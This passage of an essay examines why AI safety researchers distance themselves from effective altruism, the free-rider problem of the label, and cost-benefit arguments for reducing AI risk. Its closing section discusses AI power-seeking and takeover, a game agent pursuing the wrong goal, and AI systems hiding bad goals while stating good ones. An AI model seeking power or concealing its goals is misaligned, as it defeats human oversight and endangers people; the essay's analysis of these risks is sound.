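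One commenter replied that Hendrycks had mistaken part of the movement for the whole, since many effective altruists live outside the Bay Area, doubt strong longtermism and share his complaints. Another defended him, saying that people often decline to identify with a community because they dislike one part of it. The second commenter also guessed that an established safety researcher gains nothing from the label, so any serious reservation is enough to decide against using it. If that's right, both accuracy and reputation affect the decision, and someone with Hendrycks's doubts might have called himself a dissenting member of a more admired movement.

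People who say the label doesn't fit them disagree about what is wrong with it. Olvera complains that the public now associates EA with the claim that AI will kill us all, which many members, even in AI safety, don't believe. Yarrow, an early supporter who replied to Nanda, felt that the movement itself had changed, "from tuberculosis to transhumanism", and no longer wanted to belong to it. Yarrow added that this had nothing to do with FTX.

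*I am not an altruist* is by someone who had just started full-time work on AI alignment. They still believed in making the future as bright as possible but had stopped using the label, partly because they thought EA's style of discussion was hard on newcomers and less technical people. Another person, who discovered EA well after FTX collapsed, announced at a first meetup that they would never publicly call themselves an effective altruist. They agreed with many of the core principles, but they expected the label to make listeners picture somebody who reads a lot of blog posts and works in tech, without telling them how that person thinks charities should spend money.

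### A discounted opinion

The EA label can make listeners trust a safety researcher less even if they have nothing against EA. Safety researchers spend much of their time giving warnings that most people can't check, so they need others to trust their judgment. Listeners reasonably discount the judgment of somebody who has already joined a side, and people who use a label show that they have joined one. A forum commenter gave the example of predicting that the Yankees will win the World Series. People will take your prediction less seriously if you've told them you're a Yankees fan than if you've said only that you follow baseball.

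Academics have described this kind of suspicion, though not of the EA label itself. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed researchers focused on existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares the feeling to meeting someone trying to recruit you to their religion.

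But the community and its preoccupations were what put these academics off. A researcher who dropped the EA name in 2018 and kept talking about human extinction would probably have met the same reaction. The baseball example is also uncomfortable, because a fan who leaves his cap at home is still a fan, and the listener was right to want to know. For a committed member, the argument is closer to a reason for hiding a bias. It is much better for people who reached their views on AI without EA's help, because the label would lead listeners to discount a judgment that really was independent.

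### Trust in EA's leaders

Some people left because of how the movement's leaders behaved. The argument is that ordinary members couldn't investigate Bankman-Fried and relied on well-connected people to do it. Those people either saw warning signs and kept quiet or missed them. The commenter conflictaverse says a member could feel betrayed by either the silence or the incompetence. Another commenter cited a Time article reporting that several leaders, including MacAskill and Karnofsky, had been warned. This commenter could not recall ever getting a clear answer about what the leaders had known.

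An anonymous forum writer listed what they had learned since the collapse that made them approve less of EA. The first item was MacAskill's initial public reaction, which they read as playing down both the event and his closeness to Bankman-Fried. The writer wanted distance from MacAskill because he seemed to be distancing himself from the disgraced donor, whom he had mentored and, by this account, vouched for to Elon Musk.

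Nanda's point applies here too, since having a bad leader doesn't make an idea wrong. eNCA reports that Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told AFP that EA is better off without a leader. But a few people controlled most of the money and the main institutions, and a member who has lost faith in those people can keep every EA belief and still not want to be associated with them.

conflictaverse's own break came before FTX failed, after EA staff gave what seemed a feeble response to concerns about a popular blogger's politics. Someone else in the discussion said the concerns rested on factual errors. conflictaverse replied that a feeling of betrayal explains why a person leaves whether or not it is justified. That is correct as psychology, but anyone deciding whether other people should leave too would need to know what actually happened.

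### Keeping scandals apart

Most of these reasons concern how the label affects people who use it. Ozzie Gooen, a researcher active in the EA community, argued in 2025 that distance can also protect the movement. Bankman-Fried talked about EA constantly, which arguably helped FTX's brand, but several effective altruists were privately upset that he was creating a liability for the movement. When FTX failed, EA suffered. Gooen could easily imagine a future scandal at Anthropic, and thought it awkward in any case for a movement to tie its reputation to an AI developer. He argued that by keeping as much distance as it "semi-honestly" could, Anthropic was protecting itself from EA's bad reputation and also protecting EA from the effects of anything Anthropic might do. Gooen didn't want anyone to lie, and had mixed feelings about the Wired quotes.

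Asked whether distance is always best, Gooen said a close association can be worthwhile when both sides have strong brands and little chance of failure. He thought this was hard to get right, which may be why charities seldom tie themselves to large companies. He considered it safer to sponsor YouTube channels and podcasts, as EA groups already do. Another commenter explained that audiences know an advertiser has only bought airtime, and forgive one that leaves promptly when the host misbehaves. By contrast, the commenter said, audiences thought FTX and EA shared a purpose, which made the association more valuable while it lasted and more damaging when it ended.

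Gooen's plan separates the names but leaves the financial ties in place. One commenter on burner2's post estimated that people sympathetic to EA hold $5 billion to $30 billion or more in Anthropic shares. Another replied that this is a conflict of interest. EA groups might be less critical of Anthropic because their funders own part of it, and an outsider who learned of the shares would reasonably discount what those groups say about AI policy. A journalist covering a scandal at Anthropic would find the shareholders within a day, whatever the company had said about EA.

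Distance from EA hasn't kept Anthropic out of the movement's political troubles either. Dario Amodei disclaims the movement, yet *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the president's allies were casting him as the face of AI "doomerism", the same charge that officials were making against EA. This isn't quite a test of Gooen's idea, because Amodei's own warnings about AI would have made him a target anyway. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that the attention from the attacks is a chance to open up rather than retreat, because people are now curious about the movement.

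### Reardon's explanation

Reardon thinks many of the strategic reasons were rationalizations. In an April 2025 essay that he labeled speculative, he used the Anthropic interview as an example of the vague answers people have commonly given about EA since the FTX collapse.

He first gives the obvious explanation, that the name's reputation got worse and people distanced themselves from it for selfish or strategic reasons, without changing their minds about the ideas or about nearly all of their colleagues. Denouncing EA outright would have looked self-serving and been hard to reconcile with continuing the same work, so they quietly left the EA Forum, stopped using the term and talked about AI safety in ordinary language.

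Reardon has no objection to any of that. He thinks nobody has to promote a brand forever, and he likes the idea of a broader field. But he objects to evasion under direct questioning, because people who ask about someone's EA past usually know about it already, and a shifty answer just makes the connection look shameful. He suggests better answers that are guarded but true. For example, an Anthropic employee could say that they were involved in EA for several years, have a lot of sympathy for its core ideas, and see the company's work as distinct from them. He declines to call the actual answers lies, and allows that the reporter might have picked the worst lines.

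He offers several explanations for why such clever people answer so badly. People born between about 1985 and 2000 attended universities where even a loose connection to a disgraced person could be ruinous, and where defending yourself tended to make things worse. Organizations also hire communications advisers who recommend bland statements that please no one. Some people deny being effective altruists because they privately define the term as fanatical utilitarians who care nothing for risk, when the questioner only meant the people who go to the conferences.

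The fourth explanation, which he thinks accounts for most of the distancing, is trauma. Within about a decade, early members had seen a student philosophy club grow into a worldwide movement with more than $40 billion behind it. Then in two or three days they lost over half the money and saw their most famous supporter become a notorious criminal. They concluded that the project was doomed and that everyone blamed them, though most people outside the movement barely knew EA existed. The arguments for rebranding came afterward, and they seemed wise because high-status people in the movement were making them.

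It's hard to tell trauma from ordinary prudence, because both would lead people to avoid the name after a scandal. They can be distinguished only if the fear is much greater than the damage, and Reardon's evidence for that was his own impression that outsiders cared little. He had already conceded, in the argument about tech workers, that he had overstated outsiders' indifference.

His commenters offered other explanations. One pointed out that more effective altruists are near real power now than in 2018, and that people who don't say what they think do better in politics. Someone replied that people near power have a reason to hide a label only when it is unpopular, since otherwise they would advertise it. Another suggested that Anthropic's staff may simply disagree with much of what effective altruists say about AI companies. Another took the Wired answers as a polite way of saying "I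 don't want to talk about EA", which most listeners would recognize as a boundary rather than a statement of fact.

A commenter from Britain recalled that before 2020 many people there who worked on EA causes didn't call themselves effective altruists, so some supposedly evasive answers may be what these people would always have said. Reardon was unimpressed by the answer "I don't do labels", because people can always say how far a label fits them.

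The most careful defense of Anthropic was a comment on burner2's post. Suppose a Catholic founds a company with money from some Catholic investors, hires a few Catholics, and ten years later has lost the faith. The comment argued that the founder can honestly say this isn't a Catholic company. burner2 replied that the statements could mislead even if they were literally true. A reader who knew nothing about Anthropic would think it employed a few effective altruists, as Google might, and would never guess that many employees had joined for EA reasons. The founder in the example could avoid misleading people by adding "I used to be Catholic", which is more or less what Reardon was asking for.

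Daniela Amodei came closer to that in a later interview, comparing her position to overlapping with a political ideology without being politically affiliated. Forum readers disagreed about whether she had become more candid or could just no longer maintain her earlier public position.

### Which reasons are older than FTX

Several of the reasons for avoiding the label predate FTX's collapse in November 2022, so the collapse can't be the whole explanation. Toner objected to the wording in 2014. Hendrycks's complaints go back to the start of his PhD, years before the collapse. The academics' suspicion of the field, conflictaverse's loss of trust and the private worries about Bankman-Fried's publicity also came before it. The argument from reputation is the newest. Gooen says the label was an asset before the collapse, and Bankman-Fried used it as one. The argument from breadth is harder to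 date, but PauseAI, its clearest example, began only in 2023.

If EA became popular again, people who had dropped the label only to protect their reputation could readopt it immediately. The other reasons would mostly remain. An illustrator who wants a pause on AI still wouldn't care about comparing charities. Identifying with EA could still bias people's judgment, just as a Yankees fan's predictions about the team are no more reliable when the team is popular. Hendrycks would still reject strong longtermism, although he might mind the label less. Members who felt betrayed would want different conduct or different leaders before they came back. The case for keeping AI safety and EA separate, so that a scandal in one doesn't damage the other, would get stronger, because a movement with a good reputation has more to lose and ambitious companies would again want to use EA's good name.

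Reardon can accept most of this, because he mainly objects to how people answer questions about the label. Someone may have had good reasons to avoid the label since 2014 but become evasive about it only after FTX collapsed.

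## What dropping the label may cost

Two people who share the aims of AI safety argue that dropping the EA label has costs. Alix Pham, who works full time building up the EA community in Switzerland, argues that people who drop the label make things worse for those who keep it. Matt Reardon argues that people who drop it may also lose sight of why they cared about AI.

### The free-rider argument

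In *On owning our EA affiliation*, Pham (2024) argues that a movement gets less credit for its successes than blame for its scandals. People look for affiliations when something goes wrong, but they don't trace a success back to EA if the person responsible never mentions its influence. If sympathetic people keep quiet, EA becomes known mostly for its disasters, which gives the next person even more reason to keep quiet. Pham calls people who benefit from the movement without openly supporting it free riders. She describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by keeping quiet but everyone is worse off when they all do. Reardon cites her in a footnote to his first essay, adding that some people need to keep using the name to lessen the harm to others.

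Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people could use the label. Each person who keeps it personally loses 3 points, perhaps through missed invitations, but improves the label's reputation enough that all 100 people, including themselves, gain 0.1 points. If everyone keeps it, each person gains 10 points and loses 3, for a net gain of 7. But someone who drops it while the other 99 keep it gains 9.9 points and loses nothing.

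| Others who keep the label | Your gain if you keep it | Your gain if you drop it |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 7 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 2.1 | 5 |
| 0 | −2.9 | 0 |

Dropping the label leaves you 2.9 better off in every row, because you save 3 and lose only the 0.1 you would have given yourself. So everyone drops it and gains nothing, although each would have had 7 if everyone had kept it.

The players here are supposed to be altruists, which should make them more willing to keep the label. Someone who keeps it gives a total of 9.9 to the other 99 people, so they should keep it if they value other members' gains at even 30 percent of their own. If many effective altruists have left anyway, either they are less impartial than they hoped or they think the real numbers are different.

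One of Pham's commenters gave a good reason for the second explanation, arguing that publicly allying yourself with EA can be good for the community and still be the wrong choice overall. The commenter would be happy for politicians to take EA's good ideas and give nothing back, if that is the best way to get the ideas adopted. Suppose a policy adviser would lose a job by keeping the label, and in that job she would have done 20 units of good for the public. Keeping it would benefit the label's users by 10 units, but she would lose 3 and the public would lose 20, so an impartial adviser should drop it.

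### Changing the numbers

Pham's own experience suggests that being associated with EA can hurt someone professionally. Several times, people she asked to speak at an event, or just to share one, declined for public relations reasons, which she thinks is particularly common in policy. One person said they would gladly take part if the event had a different brand. She also once didn't get a job partly because of her EA work.

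Against this, she describes an AI governance organization, funded by Open Philanthropy, that had always been open about its founders' EA ties. She expected OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman to have hurt its reputation, but its leaders told her that outside contacts had come to them for help in making sense of the news. This is one organization's account of itself, and contacts who had lost trust in it might have stopped calling. A commenter also cited a 2020 survey in which more effective altruists reported mostly positive effects on their reputation than mostly negative ones. But the survey predates the FTX collapse, and another reader pointed out that people rarely find out about opportunities they weren't offered.

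Political attacks increase the private harm to each person who keeps the label. eNCA reports that in the autumn of 2026 the White House accused the movement, in a memo, of preferring to save "shrimp over families". If the private harm rises from 3 to 8, all 100 people are still better off keeping the label together than dropping it together, but only by 2 each, and the advantage of dropping it alone grows from 2.9 to 7.9. If the harm rises above 10, everyone does better if they all drop the label, so there is no longer a dilemma.

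However, the attacks don't harm everyone equally. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch the movement, defended it by name in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), writing that the Department of War's slogan revealed more about the department than about EA. A famous professor risks little by writing this, but a civil servant in that department might risk a career. Suppose each person who keeps the label produces a total benefit of 10, but keeping it harms 50 people by 1 each and another 50 by 12 each. The group does best if only the first 50 keep it. The free-rider argument therefore applies mainly to people who risk little by using the label.

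The argument for keeping the label assumes that everyone who uses it improves it. Bankman-Fried used it enthusiastically and did enormous damage to everyone else who used it. In a smaller case in 2026, the EA fundraising body Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda Research and a convicted fraudster, amid what Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) calls "considerable uproar". Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) objected that the hire had "traded down our collective trust", but he also wrote that nobody runs EA and that Manifund could make its own hiring decisions. CEA could refuse Manifund a platform in its own programs, such as a recruiting booth at its events.

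In the example, a person whose use of the label takes 5 from each of the 100 people cancels out the work of 50 ordinary supporters, so it would be considerate of that person to avoid the name. A bad enough scandal could also reduce what everyone else contributes. If each supporter gives less than 0.03 to each person, 100 supporters give each person less than the 3 it costs to keep the label, and the whole group should drop it. One of Pham's commenters wondered if scandals had already damaged the brand beyond repair, and wanted to see data before making a sacrifice that might be useless.

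Pham also makes an argument about tipping points, which describes a different game. She borrows it from Damon Centola's book *Change*, which discusses organizations with so few women that their colleagues treat each one as representing all women. Pham thinks EA's few open supporters are tokens of this kind, and that more of them would show outsiders how varied the movement is. Suppose that nobody gains anything until 60 people use the label, at which point all 100 gain 10. With exactly 60 supporters, none wants to leave, because leaving would reduce their own net gain from 7 to nothing. But if hardly anyone uses the label, nobody has a reason to start using it.

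Persuasion is much more likely to work in this second game, because once enough people have joined, self-interest keeps them there. In the prisoner's dilemma, they would start to leave as soon as the persuasion wore off. That seems to have happened to at least one reader. In *jws's shortform*, the EA Forum user jws looked back at the year's posts and recalled being moved by Pham's essay, but now identified with EA less than they had for a long time.

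Pham asks people only to acknowledge an affiliation with EA, and she deliberately avoids the word "identity". Several commenters who refused to call themselves effective altruists said they already tell people how much the movement has influenced them. If that is enough to improve EA's reputation, they can help with much less downside than if they adopted the label.

### Influence and drift

The free-rider argument concerns harm to other people, but in *The soul of EA is in trouble*, Reardon worries about what happens to those who leave. They took up AI safety to do good and now seek influence to advance AI safety, and he fears that they will eventually want only the influence. He compares them to a politician who starts as an idealist, makes one compromise after another, and ends up voting to add $5 trillion to the national debt to avoid letting the team down.

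Reardon's main example is a retreat, which he says he has fictionalized. A local EA group had taken a neutral name but kept roughly the same causes. About 25 people came, and he guesses that three or four were vegetarian or vegan; before 2023, he would have expected about 70 percent. When someone gave a short talk on earning to give, he expected hard questions about which charities work best, but most people just nodded, a few asked if this wasn't the government's job, and a few were mildly offended. Almost all the rest of the retreat was about AI.

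Because the story is partly invented, it can illustrate Reardon's worry but can't show how common the problem is. It also leaves out whether the people at the retreat had stopped caring about charity or were newcomers who never had. If they were newcomers, the cause was a change in who the group recruited, which may be just as bad from Reardon's point of view.

His complaint about BlueDot's introductory reading is also about recruitment. He understands why organizers are tempted to start with milder problems. The students are impressive, so organizers can give them the course they want, help them get jobs at good organizations, and trust them to learn the purpose of the work there. But he says those organizations are also taking up lower-stakes questions to look credible, so the new employees may never learn it. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, was glad that BlueDot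 had since added readings on AI-enabled coups to a course on AGI strategy, though he thought it could go much further.

One of Reardon's commenters distinguished three ways in which people who seek influence can drift:

- **Waiting too long.** They never stop caring about existential risk, but there is always more influence to gain, and they don't start using it until it is too late.
- **Changing gradually.** The commenter takes this from a story by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which Gandhi accepts money for a pill that makes him slightly more willing to commit murder, and therefore more willing to take the next pill. An organization can change in the same way. It hires well-connected outsiders, its culture shifts a little, and the staff who care most about existential risk leave, which shifts it further.
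- **Following status.** Among effective altruists, people gain status by being frugal and working on existential risk. In Washington or Silicon Valley they gain it by building products or taking up popular issues, so the same desire for approval leads them somewhere else.

The commenter guessed the third was the most common. Reardon thought all three were happening and reinforcing one another, but he wasn't sure how much each contributed.

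The EA label has little to do with the first two problems. Someone who waits too long needs a deadline, and an organization that is changing gradually needs to hire carefully. The third problem depends more on the company people keep than on what they call themselves. A researcher who stops saying "effective altruist" but still has dinner with the same friends will still want their approval. The label also doesn't offer much protection, as Bankman-Fried showed. Anyone could adopt the habit Reardon suggests for people who believe their AI project helps the world most, which is to occasionally face the horrors of factory farming and explain why their project matters more.

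The main reply to Reardon is the case for a broad alliance whose members need only share an aim. Airline inspectors, for example, don't have to agree on why plane crashes are bad. Claire Zabel, who worked at Open Philanthropy, made a version of this argument in June 2022, before the FTX collapse. She recommended that people recruiting for work on existential risk talk more about the risks themselves and less about EA and longtermism. MacAskill, who quotes her, thinks this may have been good advice at the time but that people have since gone too far in that direction.

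The reply works well for extinction, which is bad under almost every moral theory. It works less well for questions such as whether AI systems could have interests of their own, where people's answers depend on what they value. Reardon also doubts that the worst dangers will always be obvious to people who have never thought about what they are ultimately trying to achieve. But an organization could address much of his worry without mentioning EA, by writing down exactly which harms it exists to prevent and checking its projects against the list every year.

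### How EA's own institutions responded

CEA first responded by insisting that EA is more than any single cause. In August 2024, soon after becoming chief executive, Robinson (2024) wrote in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* that "EA is not AI safety". He named four principles that CEA would promote instead: people should care more about helping a thousand people than ten, look for the truth rather than defend their own ideas, help those who need it most regardless of how near or similar they are, and accept that limited time and money require choices.

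Robinson's career supports this approach. A friend tried for years to interest him in AI safety, but he saw it as "a delusion of privileged tech bros". He then took a job at Open Philanthropy because he liked the idea of helping others as much as he could. There he met people who worried about AI but were often vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the poor, and they eventually changed his mind. A field that recruited only through arguments about AI would have missed him, though it might also have gained people whom the moral language puts off.

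He conceded there was a case for splitting up the movement, partly because a scandal in AI safety can hurt animal welfare activists who had nothing to do with it. CEA also treated causes less evenly than the slogan suggests. Of the main-stage sessions on specific causes at the 2023 EA Global conferences, 64 percent were about existential risk, 21 percent about global health and 15 percent about animals. Most of CEA's money came from an Open Philanthropy team that focused on dangerous technologies, and Robinson acknowledged that this limited what CEA could do for other causes.

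The Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) second response was to work on the name itself. Its strategy for 2025 and 2026 listed improving the brand as an example of a public good that somebody had to take responsibility for providing. This is a standard answer to free riding, since one organization funds what individuals won't. CEA said that success would include more "willingness to associate with EA". In the worked example, a supporter would still gain 2.8 by dropping the label even if each supporter contributed 0.2 instead of 0.1. CEA therefore has to make the label less of a disadvantage to the people who use it, so that an employer doesn't mind seeing "effective altruism" on a CV.

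*CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reported that the number of people engaging with CEA's programs grew by 20 to 25 percent in 2025, after two years of decline. CEA had aimed for 10 percent at most. But someone can count toward the total by viewing three pages of a website, and nobody has to call themselves an effective altruist to attend a conference. The number of people who logged in to the EA Forum rose by only 1 percent.

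MacAskill had been much more critical of brand work in October 2025. He argued that since the FTX collapse the core of the movement had adopted a "PR mentality", asking what was good for EA's image rather than which ideas were true and important. He thought the main results were that online discussion had withered and more people believed EA was finished. Since EA will be controversial whatever it does, he argued, further controversy would do it little harm, and its members might as well say what they think. This is more convincing for the movement than for individuals, because a junior official whose employer has never heard of EA still has a lot to lose.

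MacAskill wants people who are well established in their careers to "own their EA affiliation", feel some "civic duty" to do so, and perhaps discuss EA in a couple of podcasts or blog posts a year. Those he consulted about AI told him privately that they loved EA but were busy. This suggests that lack of time, rather than shame, holds some of them back, although people who agree to comment on MacAskill's drafts are probably fonder of EA than most.

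He also worried that people would come to see EA as just a "bootloader" for AI safety, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. He wanted the movement to take up neglected questions about advanced AI, including the welfare of AI systems and the risk that a small group could use AI to seize power. He strongly agreed with the principles-first approach, but feared that people were using it as an excuse for sticking to the same old causes. AI safety groups were often replacing EA groups on university campuses, and he thought campuses should have both where possible. The best counterargument he had heard was that AI safety was growing rapidly, and a campus with only an EA group would miss out on that growth.

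Robinson was still making the principles-first argument in November 2026, after weeks of political attacks. He told AFP that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis in EA but that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", eNCA reports. He also said that EA's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to sincerely misunderstand them, and that the movement could explain itself better.

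## Whether concern about AI risk needs longtermism or effective altruism

A person can reject longtermism, or never have heard of it, and still have a reason to work on AI safety. The argument has four steps:

1. Advanced AI has a non-trivial chance of killing most of the people who are alive now or will be born soon.
2. Ordinary morality and public policy already condemn risks of that size.
3. People can reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.
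4. So they should reduce it, whether or not distant generations count for anything.

The second step, the moral one, assumes very little. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* says in its subtitle that curbing existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas". The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch criticizes both longtermism and EA and works mainly on the harm AI does now, but its *Position Paper* says it also takes long-term risks seriously.

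Most disagreement is about the facts in steps 1 and 3. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* sets out a similar list of premises, concludes only that AI risk calls for urgent investigation and precautions, and asks dissenters which premise they reject. In a January 2026 reply, a commenter objected to the estimate of the risk and then to the conclusion.

### "You and everyone you know"

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Scott Alexander (2022) argued that effective altruists could raise concern about AI risk without first persuading people that their descendants in the year 30,000 matter as much as they do. He was writing in the spring of 2022, when longtermism was becoming the movement's public face. FTX's Future Fund was promising to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and MacAskill was about to publish a book on the subject. Alexander cited a report by Ajeya Cotra that gave a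 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. He warned that if it went wrong, it could kill his readers "and everyone you know". He thought the debate should be about whether that danger was real.

Alexander had trouble inventing a case in which longtermism would change the decision. He imagined a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and taking a 1 percent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to somebody who counts only the people involved. A longtermist would also count the descendants who would never be born, and would choose the chance of preventing the war. But nobody can lift a billion people out of poverty with certainty, and Alexander admitted that he assumed this to make the two options equal.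 He also said that philosophers who are motivated by longtermism should say so.

In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, Neel Nanda (2022), who had recently joined Anthropic, reduced the argument further, to two claims: that AI has at least a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and that biological threats have at least a 0.1 percent chance. He thought either claim was enough to justify a career working on that risk. His own estimate for AI was 10 to 20 percent, with a lot of uncertainty.

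Nanda himself worked full time on AI safety, though he was very skeptical of utilitarianism, cared much more about people alive now than about people in the distant future, and didn't really identify as a longtermist. He said these disagreements with other effective altruists had "basically no important implications for my actions". He thought newcomers were right to find the two claims weird, and he wanted to spend the time on those claims instead of on moral philosophy.

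### What a government should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley ask how much the US government would spend to prevent global catastrophes if it treated them the way it treats car crashes and air pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

The calculation starts from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 percent existential risk from AI, a 3 percent existential risk from engineered pandemics and a 5 percent risk of full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one occurring is about 17 percent, or about 1.85 percent per decade if spread evenly. The world will have fewer than nine billion people for the next decade, so an event that kills five billion gives each American at least a five-in-nine chance of dying.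 The average American therefore has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such an event in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then list things the government could do, from prototype vaccines to research on making AI systems do what people intend. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average.

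US agencies measure the benefit of saving lives in dollars with the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death or the extra wages they demand for a slightly higher one. At the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, $7 million, the lives the package would save are worth $1.27 trillion. That falls to $646 billion if, as Shulman and Thornley assume, the government pays all the costs now, gets the benefit only in ten years, and discounts at 7 percent a year. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits exceed the costs even if only those people are counted. With the numbers Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a 0.5-point reduction in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

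Several of these inputs come from standard government practice, but the 0.1-point figure is the authors' own estimate. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but they are judging programs that mostly don't exist yet.

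The package as a whole could also pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI spending in it would not. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package, and Shulman and Thornley say the pandemic measures would be worth buying just to prevent another COVID-19. The AI spending should therefore be tested separately. On their harshest assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI is worth the cost if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

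### A worked example

The sums are simpler for extinction, because everybody dies. Suppose the United States has 340 million people and a program cuts their risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. It saves 340,000 lives on average, and at $10 million a life that is worth $3.4 trillion. The general formula is:

value = 340 million × $10 million × (risk of extinction) × (share of the risk removed if the program works) × (chance that it works)

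| Risk of extinction | Share removed if it works | Chance it works | Expected lives saved | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 100% | 340,000 | $3.4 trillion |
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 34,000 | $340 billion |
| 0.1% | 10% | 10% | 3,400 | $34 billion |
| 0.01% | 10% | 1% | 34 | $340 million |

A $10 billion program is a good buy in the first three rows and a bad one in the fourth. It breaks even at 1,000 expected lives, which means cutting the risk by about 3 in a million. (Discounting at 7 percent for ten years would roughly halve every value in the table.)

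A skeptic can therefore support the spending even if they think extinction is very unlikely and doubt that the spending will work. But this case for it relies on a guess, because nobody can measure a change of 3 in a million, and Alexander says that people can't reliably calculate numbers that low.

Worse, the program could do harm. A commenter on Nanda's post objected that a problem's importance isn't enough, because someone also needs a good plan for reducing the 1 percent risk. The commenter added that many people in both AI and biology think careless work would make things substantially worse. Suppose a program has a 55 percent chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points and a 45 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is only 0.01 points, and its value falls from $3.4 trillion to $340 billion. At 50–50 odds, the program's expected value is zero, however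 large the risk is. Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument, and longtermism doesn't strengthen it, because someone who cares about distant generations has just as much reason to avoid making things worse.

### What longtermism still changes

Longtermism affects how much people should be willing to sacrifice to reduce existential risk. Shulman and Thornley reject one well-known longtermist argument as a guide for governments because it demands too much. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, then almost any sacrifice is worth making for a tiny reduction in existential risk. A government that believed this might raise taxes, cut Social Security and medical care, and build underground colonies whose residents never leave. Voters would not accept these policies. Cost-benefit analysis justifies much smaller sacrifices, because it is based on what people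 will pay for their own safety.

Longtermism also affects which risks get priority. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 percent, and the chance of one from which humanity never recovers at about 0.1 percent. For people alive today, the 5 percent risk matters most, because a nuclear war could kill billions of them even if civilization recovers. A longtermist focuses mainly on the 0.1 percent risk, and with the same budget would probably move some money from preventing nuclear war to reducing risks from AI and pandemics.

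The difference is clearest for disasters that leave survivors. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everybody. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the second war is about 1 percent worse, since it kills an extra 80 million. Parfit, who also counted future lives, thought it was many times worse. Removing a 1 percent risk of a disaster that kills nine people in ten would therefore save more people now alive than removing a 0.5 percent risk of extinction, but a longtermist would usually choose to remove the extinction risk. Nanda accepts that the distinction matters to longtermists but says he cares less about it, since the collapse of civilization would be bad enough.

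The extreme case is a refuge, a large shelter where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. It would save hardly anyone now alive, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments may build refuges if citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for the future. A contribution of $5 per American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

They think that, apart from refuges, a strongly longtermist policy would lower existential risk only slightly more than one that follows cost-benefit analysis, because the cost-benefit policy would already fund the best measures and further measures would overlap with them. In their example, an engineered disease has a 10 percent chance of spreading beyond a thousand people, and then a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research halves the chance of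 spread, and early detection halves the chance that spread leads to catastrophe. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other removes only 0.25 more. The reasoning is sound, but the example uses made-up numbers, and they don't estimate how much more risk the longtermist policy would remove.

In a 2022 reply to Alexander, MacAskill doubted that longtermists and everyone else would keep agreeing. He preferred to promote goals rather than means, because the best means can change. For example, people who ate less meat for their health may have switched from beef to chicken, which is worse for animals because it takes many more chickens to produce the same amount of meat. Similarly, people who joined the field only to avoid dying might leave if AI progress slowed. They might also ignore a future in which everybody survives but someone uses AI to lock in bad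 values. People alive today have their own reasons to fear a permanent dictatorship, but they have less at stake if it starts after they die.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes both the high estimates of AI risk and the value of reducing it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he examines the argument that AI systems will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. He agrees that power is useful but argues that it doesn't follow that AI systems will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

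People who expect a catastrophe usually answer that AI systems won't care about such things, because training will give them the wrong goals. Thorstad accepts that this happens to some degree. One game-playing system that was supposed to open chests learned to collect keys instead. But an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would also have the wrong goals, and it would be harmless. The prediction of catastrophe requires an enormous error, and he says no known example comes close. As evidence that language models understand more than the key collector did, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

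That last piece of evidence is weak, because a system can describe the right thing to do and then do something else, and Thorstad himself points out that a system with bad goals would have a reason to hide them. The bank robbery point is much better, because it shows that a system won't necessarily take over just because power would be useful to it. But a gap in an argument for high risk doesn't show that the risk is low. If Thorstad persuaded someone to cut their estimate from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, they would still be in the third row of the table, where $10 billion is well spent.

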